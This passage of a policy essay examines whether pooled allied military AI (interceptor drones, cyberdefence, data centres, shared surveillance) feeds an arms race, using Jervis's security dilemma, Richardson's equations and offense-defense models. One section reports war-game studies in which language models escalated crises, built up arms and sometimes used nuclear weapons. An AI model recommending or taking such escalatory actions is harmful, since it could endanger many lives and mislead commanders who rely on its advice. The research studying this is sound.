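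People can also override software that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Whether approval becomes a formality depends largely on the workload, which commanders can estimate in advance. If 50 drones cross a border in ten minutes and a proper check takes 30 seconds, the checks add up to 25 minutes of work. One person would have only 12 seconds for each drone, so the job needs three people. Malware that spreads through a network in 45 seconds leaves too little time for human approval, however many people are available.

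A check that has become a formality can be worse than none, because a government that trusts it may relax the other limits on a system. Suppose software proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 20 are mistaken. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the mistakes lets 4 through, and one who catches 10 per cent lets 18 through. Both approve almost all the attacks, so the government may not be able to tell from the record of approvals how many mistakes a reviewer is missing.

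Requiring a person to approve each action seems worthwhile when the action could kill people and there is time to assess the situation, as with an unidentified aircraft far from any city. For fast intrusions and large drone attacks, people are more useful setting the system's limits beforehand and stopping it when something looks wrong. A government that requires approval for every interceptor should also have to show how many trained people will be on shift overnight.

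## Whether pooled AI defence feeds an arms race

The allies know what limits they have set for their shared systems, but Russia and China mostly have to guess. For example, a Russian general who learns of new drones along Lithuania's border can't read the secret rules about where they may fly. If Russia prepares for the worst by building more weapons, the allies may end up spending more without being any safer.

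### The security dilemma

In what scholars call the security dilemma, one side's defensive measures make the other feel less safe, so it arms in turn. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts this with ordinary life, where bars on a window alarm only burglars. Before the First World War, a navy big enough to protect Britain's trade could also cut off Germany's. Good intentions don't solve the problem, because a rival also has to worry about the next government.

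Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memo, Britain would gain an advantage if only it built one, and would be much worse off if only Russia did. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing, but that was still better than letting Russia build alone, so the memo favoured building. It did not mention the possibility that neither country would build.

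The severity of the dilemma depends on whether defence is easier than attack and whether a rival can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. One test of whether defence is easier is whether a country has to spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces. Another is whether, with the weapons both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait. Jervis combines the possible answers to these two questions into four situations.

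| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals can't tell defence from attack | Arms races are likely, and in a crisis both sides are tempted to strike first | There is some rivalry, but both sides can be fairly safe |
| Rivals can tell defence from attack | Aggression is possible, but an aggressor's purchases give warning | Very stable |

Governments' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage matter as much as the truth. Before 1914 most European leaders thought a quick attack would win the next war, so they armed heavily and felt they had to move first. They learned they were wrong only after the war had started, when trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage.

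### Applying the questions to the four capabilities

Automated cyberdefence does badly on both questions at present. Attackers probably have the advantage wherever organisations patch slowly, and the UK AI Security Institute's tests showed that the best models can break into a well-built network that nobody is monitoring. An outsider also can't tell whether a model is searching for flaws to repair them or to exploit them. Repairs are less ambiguous, since a patch can't break into anything, but they can add pressure in a crisis. If a rival government is holding a secret flaw in an ally's power grid in reserve, faster repairs give it a reason to use the flaw early, before the ally fixes it.

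Interceptor drones are often cheaper than the drones they destroy. They also come close to Jervis's idea of a purely defensive weapon, one that can keep an enemy out but can't enter the enemy's territory. But Jervis warns that even anti-aircraft weapons can support an attack. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences that covered the battlefield, and interceptors that travel with an army could protect an attack in the same way. Long-range attack drones are plainly offensive. A factory that makes interceptors could probably switch to some kinds of attack drone, so a rival that counts factories instead of drones may assume they will be used to make attack drones.

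A data centre is as immobile as a fort, but its work can support an attack, and a rival can't tell from outside whether a computer is being used to plan the evacuation of Tallinn or to choose targets near St Petersburg. Data centres could also give both sides a reason to strike first, as Jervis points out that weapons do when they are easy to destroy in their bases. If the allies could not fight well without three or four data centres, an enemy that expected war would have a reason to hit them on the first day, and the allies would have a reason to act before losing them.

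A shared radar picture can direct an attack as well as warn of one, and NATO is connecting its Maven system to weapons. This complicates Jervis's classification of warning systems, which would seem to include most shared surveillance, as purely defensive. The most dangerous case involves nuclear forces. Russia counts on its missile submarines and mobile launchers being hard to find, so that it could still retaliate after a first strike. Jervis thought missile submarines were stabilising for this reason, and considered the equipment for finding them threatening. If allied software became very good at tracking these forces, Russia might treat a system meant to detect an invasion as preparation for a strike on its nuclear forces. Russian planners may not wait for proof that NATO's shared systems can do such tracking, though no public evidence shows that they can.

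### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, started describing the causes of war in equations while he served in an ambulance unit during the First World War. His model treats an arms race as a chain of reactions. One side's arms, x, change at the rate

dx/dt = k × y − a × x + g,

where y is the rival's stock of arms. The number k measures how strongly the country reacts to that stock, and a measures how much the cost of its own arms holds it back. The constant g is a push that doesn't depend on the rival's arms, such as an old grievance. A second equation of the same form describes the rival.

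If both sides have the same k, a and g, their arms stop growing when x = g ÷ (a − k). In the table, k = 0.5 and g = 1, the numbers are treated as yearly rates, and both sides start at 2.

| Restraint from cost (a) | Where arms settle | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 7.1 | 9.6 |
| 0.4 | Nowhere, they grow without limit | 22.6 | 231 |

Once a falls below k, the cost of arms no longer holds back the reaction to the rival. This would be hard to notice in time, because after two years the third race has reached only 4.7, compared with 3.5 for the second.

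Cheap drones lower a, since the same number of weapons is less of a burden. Pooling also lowers a, because sharing the cost is one of the main reasons to pool. But k could fall too, since rivals would presumably react less if they could see that new weapons were defensive. With a = 0.4, reducing k from 0.5 to 0.3 on both sides would make the race settle at 10 instead of growing endlessly.

When the two sides differ, the race settles if a × b is greater than k × l, where b and l are the rival's values of a and k. An alliance that restrains its spending more than its rival does can therefore stabilise the race, but it will end up with fewer arms than the rival. If a is 1 and b is 0.4, with everything else as before, the alliance settles at 6 and the rival at 10.

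Richardson assumed that countries react at once. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) adds a delay for intelligence work, parliamentary debates and building factories, and shows that a slow response can destabilise an arms race that would otherwise settle. For two identical sides, the formula for the longest delay at which the race still settles simplifies to π ÷ (2 × (a + k)). With a = 1 and k = 0.5, that is about one year. If the delay is longer, the two sides take turns overshooting, by more each time. Faster drone production might therefore calm an arms race, even though faster decisions in a crisis are usually dangerous. The equations describe quantities of arms, not the decision to go to war, so they don't support Faria and Martynyuk's conclusion that peace is impossible beyond a certain reaction time,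 even if both sides want it.

### What the model leaves out

Richardson wrote that his equations describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think". They contain no diplomacy or strategy, and no budget limit beyond the restraint represented by *a*. Smith (2020) adds in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that it isn't clear what *x* and *y* should measure. This was already a problem with warships, and it is worse with AI, since a thousand copies of a model are not a thousand times as powerful as one.

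Smith also notes that, in the model, three countries can be unstable together even when each pair would be stable alone. For example, with a = 0.5 and k = 0.3, the arms levels of two rivals settle. With three rivals, each reacts to two others with a combined strength of 0.6, which exceeds a, so their arms grow without limit. This is a bigger concern in Asia, where several armed rivals watch one another, than in Europe, where most countries near Russia belong to one alliance.

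The evidence for the model is fairly weak. Richardson found that military spending in the two alliances of 1908 to 1914 grew exponentially, as his equations predict. But exponential growth can also come from arms industries lobbying at home, or from both sides reacting to a third country. Smith reports that most reviews find limited evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan were one of the better cases. Their spending from 1962 to 1997 seemed to fit the model, but the pattern broke down around the time both countries became nuclear powers.

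The model's most important omission for allied AI is probably the difference between offensive and defensive arms. It counts an interceptor drone and a cruise missile of the same value as equal threats. The model is useful for showing how cheap weapons and strong reactions can combine to speed up a race, but not for forecasting how many drones Russia will build.

### What happens as both sides invest more

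Jervis mostly attributes the balance between attack and defence to a period's technology and geography. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, show that it can also shift just because both sides spend more, even if neither gains on the other. In several kinds of conflict, they expect growing investment to help attackers at first and defenders later.

Software flaws are their clearest example. An attacker and a defender search separately for flaws in a program that has 100. If each finds 10 at random, they will seldom find the same ones, so the attacker has about nine that the defender doesn't know about. If each finds 90, the defender has found nearly everything, and the attacker again has only about nine. The attacker does best when each finds 50, which leaves about 25 that the defender doesn't know about. This assumes that the defender repairs every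 flaw it finds. The last column of the table shows the result if it repairs only half.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker if the defender repairs all it finds | Usable by the attacker if the defender repairs half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

When defenders repair only half of the flaws they find, better tools keep helping the attacker, and the number of usable flaws keeps rising until it reaches 50. Slow patching can therefore cancel the long-run advantage that defenders should get from AI. Garfinkel and Dafoe also find that defenders do better when both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws. The three models in the Echo study agreed little, so this finding isn't encouraging either.

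In missile defence, by contrast, more spending on both sides means more damage. If each defensive missile has a 50 per cent chance of hitting and both sides fire equal numbers, then on average 5 of 10 attacking missiles get through, or 500 of 1,000. Defenders can't fill the sky with missiles, because the missiles would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought it plausible, but far from certain, that drone swarms would eventually favour defenders, because defending drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. Many of today's interceptor drones destroy themselves along with their target, so for now they behave more like missiles.

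A partial shift towards defence may not help much. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two countries that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are then enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage rather than a large one. If that is right, allies could make some progress in defence and still be in this worst case.

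### Evidence of racing

Russia and China were developing military AI well before NATO leaders announced a warfighting cloud. President Putin has said that whoever wins the AI race "will be the ruler of the world". In 2024, Herzog and Kunertova wrote that Russia rejected international limits on AI weapons, was interested in drone swarms and already used machine learning in nuclear command systems. Chinese defence documents named the United States as the main adversary and presented military technology as a possible equaliser. China's policy of military-civil fusion also gives its armed forces access to what private companies develop.

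These stated reasons have more to do with American power and national status than with anything allies share. Russia also needs drones for its war in Ukraine and would be building them whatever NATO did. NATO, too, has motives that don't depend on a race. Herzog and Kunertova mention the shrinking number of young Europeans, whom machines might partly replace in armies, and a wish to set safety standards before others do. But the allies also want to keep a technological lead, which two rivals can't both have.

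The United States is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the Pentagon's drone efforts. An internal memo of 30 November 2026 sets a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The command is national rather than allied, but Russia and China may see little difference, particularly if allied drones and sensors end up connected to it.

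Smaller wars speed up the competition. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) describe Ukraine as a laboratory that has cut development times from years to months. They find that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea now trade battlefield lessons and develop systems together. Iranian attack drones improve through use in Ukraine, and the lessons are applied to weapons that Iran later gives to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. China supplies an estimated 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. This is compatible with the CSIS study that traced most AI-related parts to American companies, because Chinese dealers can sell American chips.

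This network closely resembles the allies' sharing of Ukraine's battlefield footage and drone designs. Each side can cite the other's sharing as the reason for its own.

Kempkey and colleagues consider it close to certain that smaller wars speed the spread of AI weapons, but they leave open whether this makes war between great powers more likely. Arms races are most dangerous between established rivals such as the United States and China. On the other hand, cheap drones and constant surveillance have led to ruinous losses in armoured attacks in Ukraine, which suggests that defence has become stronger relative to attack. Kempkey and colleagues also cite the analyst Paul Scharre, who argued in 2021 that military AI spending was growing far too slowly to count as an arms race. That argument looks weaker after the spending plans of 2026, but his other point, that AI is a general technology and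 not a countable weapon, still holds.

None of these studies tests whether pooling itself feeds a race. To show that it does, researchers would need to find Russian or Chinese programmes that grew because allies shared a system and would not have grown if each ally had bought its own. American power and the war in Ukraine are so much larger as causes of this growth that the separate effect of pooling may be impossible to measure.

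### Evidence of restraint

Governments and companies have shown some restraint. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was one sentence long and included no means of checking compliance, but it covered the most dangerous use of AI. Herzog and Kunertova report that in October 2022 Boston Dynamics and several other robot makers pledged not to arm their products. The pledge probably did very little to slow the spread of armed robots, because military customers have plenty of other suppliers.

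Governments also still take time over dangerous incidents when they can. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, and early reports blamed Russia. By the next day, Polish and NATO leaders had concluded it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defence missile. Nobody had to decide how to respond in the first ten minutes, and a system designed to retaliate that fast would have acted on the wrong information.

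### AI models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had a language model play eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from actions ranging from negotiations to nuclear strikes. The researchers tried five models, and all of them escalated, sometimes suddenly and even in scenarios that began without a conflict. The models tended to build up arms against one another, much as Richardson's equations would predict, and on rare occasions launched nuclear weapons.

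Newer models have not behaved much better than those old ones. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three of them play 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games.

It is hard to draw conclusions about real crises from how models behave in war games. It was clear, or could be inferred, that nobody would die, and people in war games also do things they would probably never do in office. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to more than 200 national security experts and to language models. The experts' and models' choices were broadly similar but differed on some specific actions. Comparing models with people is more informative than watching models play alone, because it shows which mistakes come from the model and which from the game.

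None of the four shared capabilities puts a language model in charge of a country. An interceptor's recognition software only picks out objects in images, so it can't decide to escalate. The experiments are more relevant to headquarters staff who ask a model to list their options. If every ally uses the same model and it tends to recommend escalation, officers in several capitals could get the same aggressive advice at the same time and mistake it for independent agreement.

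### Secrecy and overestimation

Alliances boast about their plans and hide the details, which encourages rivals to overestimate them. In the Ankara declaration, allies promised a warfighting cloud and powerful AI models, but NATO's prototype for secret data is meant for about 100 users. Russian intelligence may know how small the prototype is, but if it doesn't, a cautious planner will assume that the cloud works. A rival could also count the same drones twice, once in a national budget and again in a NATO total such as the $40 billion for Drone Edge.

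The United States made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs later showed it had only a handful, but by then the American build-up was well under way.

In Richardson's model, if each side believes the other has 50 per cent more arms than it really does, the effect is the same as raising k from 0.5 to 0.75. With a = 1, arms settle at 4 instead of 2. With a = 0.6, a race that would have settled at 10 grows without limit. The allies could reduce such overestimates by publishing rough figures, such as the number and range of their interceptors, while keeping their locations and software secret. But they may not want to correct a rival that overestimates them, because the overestimate also helps to deter it.

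### Automated systems that react to one another

Two automated systems can escalate together even if each follows sensible rules. NATO's software might detect that Russian air defence radars have switched on near Kaliningrad and recommend extra surveillance flights. Russian software could classify the flights as preparation for a strike and recommend switching on more radars. The exchange fades if each response is 80 per cent as large as the step that prompted it, but grows if each is 110 per cent as large. Neither side's engineers can test the two systems together beforehand, because they know only their own.

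Something like this happened on the American stock market on 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs responded to one another's sales. The main index fell by about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss within roughly half an hour. An automatic five-second pause in trading on one exchange helped to stop the fall, but armed forces have no equivalent institution that can pause both sides.

Alliances complicate the loop because members set their systems differently. If one ally's software responds more aggressively than the others', Russia may read its action as a decision by all of NATO, and the other allies could be drawn into a conflict they didn't choose. The allies could at least agree on a maximum automatic response for every shared system and require an officer to approve anything beyond it.

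### Leaks to rivals

Leaks can speed up an arms race, because the allies have to spend more to restore the lead they lose. A rival can also get the technology by capturing equipment. In 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone and later built drones modelled on it.

The damage from a leak depends on what the thief gets. Russia could use a stolen interceptor design to protect its refineries from Ukrainian drones, which would hurt Ukraine but not threaten Tallinn. A stolen frontier model that finds software flaws is far more dangerous, because the thief could use it to attack straight away. Even close allies should therefore share defensive equipment more freely than models with strong offensive uses.

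### The case for deterrence

The security dilemma applies to countries that would be content with what they have if they felt safe. Many allied governments reply that Russia isn't one of them, because it invaded Ukraine in 2022 to conquer it. A country that wants territory attacks because it expects to succeed, not because it feels threatened by its neighbours' interceptors, so restraint in building defences makes war more likely.

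Jervis takes this objection seriously, and his own historical example supports it. After the First World War, Britain and to a lesser extent France worried about provoking Germany and adopted a relaxed military posture. This would have suited a contented Germany, but Hitler's Germany used the time to develop ways to break through their defences. Herzog and Kunertova note that European defence spending fell after the 2008 financial crisis. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded Ukraine on a much larger scale in 2022. European restraint evidently did not lead Russia to hold back, although Ukraine was outside NATO and Russia also complained about the alliance's expansion.

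Richardson's equations can express the same argument. Suppose both sides have k = 0.5 and a = 1, but Russia has a constant push of 3 and the allies have 1. Arms settle at 3.3 for the allies and 4.7 for Russia. If the allies stop reacting to Russian arms, their own arms settle at 1 and Russia's at 3.5. Russia's arms fall by a quarter, but its advantage over the allies grows from about 1.4 to 1 to 3.5 to 1.

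Weapons held by an alliance are also fairly unlikely to be used for conquest. Jervis observes that coalitions of rough equals usually defend the existing order, because partners in a conquest would quarrel over the gains. Most of the great campaigns of expansion have been led by a single dominant country. NATO needs the agreement of 32 governments before it acts, which makes a surprise attack on Russia very hard to organise. A shared drone fleet should therefore worry Moscow less than the same fleet under one national leader. However, NATO members are not rough equals, and the United States can act alone with much of what it shares, which weakens this argument.

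The case for deterrence seems convincing for interceptors, software repairs and early warning. These make an attack less likely to succeed, and they do little harm if the allies have misjudged Russia's intentions. The case is weaker for tools that could disable a rival's power grid or find its nuclear submarines, because those would frighten even a government that only wanted to be left alone. Deterrence also doesn't prevent wars that start by mistake, since an enemy with no wish to attack can still misread a stray drone.

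### Limits on offensive functions

Governments have occasionally agreed to limit weapons in ways that protect both sides. Under the Washington naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. This made it hard for either country to attack the other at home, although Japan later abandoned the agreements.

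Allies could limit the range of drones they station near a border, or build interceptors without the parts needed to strike ground targets. Physical limits are more convincing than software ones, because an inspector can estimate a drone's range from the size of its battery, while an engineer could remove a software limit in minutes. But allies can't limit every weapon this way. Jervis notes that a peaceful country may need offensive weapons to recover territory it loses at the start of a war, and Estonia is small enough to lose much of its territory quickly. Ukraine has also used long-range drones to hit the airfields that Russian bombers attack from.

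### Sharing repairs with everyone

When an allied agency finds a flaw in common software, the patch can protect Russian and Chinese users as well as allied ones. Few other measures make both an ally and its rivals safer, and this one needs no treaty. It already happens to a large extent because software makers normally release the same update worldwide. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, sharing patches helps both sides reach the point where defenders have found nearly all the flaws.

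Allied governments would have to disclose software flaws that their own intelligence agencies want to exploit. The exchange would also be unequal at first. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, and Western officials fear that its intelligence services see them before a patch exists. Still, an alliance that depends heavily on commercial software has more to lose from unrepaired flaws than most of its rivals, so it would probably gain from publishing repairs even if nobody else did.

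### Hotlines and pauses

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link between their leaders in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages travelled. A modern equivalent would connect the officers who supervise automated systems. A NATO officer could tell a Russian counterpart that a drone has lost its control link and is drifting towards Kaliningrad, and give its position and expected landing point.

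A hotline call is useful only if the person who answers can stop the system. Each side would need an officer with that authority on duty at all times, and a way to pause every ally's systems. An enemy could also lie during a call to gain a few minutes, so neither side would pause its defences completely because of one. Hotlines are still worth having because they cost little and help with accidents, though they don't help with deliberate attacks.

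### Verification

Arms control usually requires each side to check what the other has, and software is much harder to count than missiles. Belfield proposes counting AI chips instead. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of them, and many steps in making them depend on only one to three companies, whereas each of the goods covered by nuclear export rules has between six and 59 manufacturers. Inspectors could visit large data centres and check that nobody had tampered with the chips. They could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. These challenges would not reveal the content of the work to inspectors.

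This might work for training new frontier models, but rivals would learn little from it about how armed forces use existing ones. By the earlier estimate, the chips for NATO's current cyberdefence work would fit in one room, and drones carry chips that schools can buy. NATO would also not let Russian inspectors into a data centre that holds its secrets. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of his plan for an allied AI project. That is realistic, but the race could run for years before verification begins.

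Simpler measures would be quicker. Under the Vienna Document, European countries, Russia and others agreed to announce exercises that involve at least 9,000 troops. Russia stopped exchanging the required military data in 2023, but countries could revive the idea if relations improve. The threshold would have to change, because an exercise with 1,000 people and 10,000 drones would fall below it.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

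On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text. The governments did not decide whether the text will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

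Agreed definitions would be useful even without a treaty. If governments agreed on what counts as an interceptor that attacks only uncrewed aircraft, allies could show that theirs qualify, and rivals could more easily tell defence from attack. Rules on weapons that choose human targets would matter more for civilians but would be harder to check, because the same drone can fly with or without a person approving its targets.

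The talks cover only a small part of what allies are pooling. They are about weapons, so they are unlikely to limit cyberdefence, secure data centres or shared surveillance. They are also slow, and the Pentagon's new command should have been operating for about a year by the time the experts finish in late 2028.
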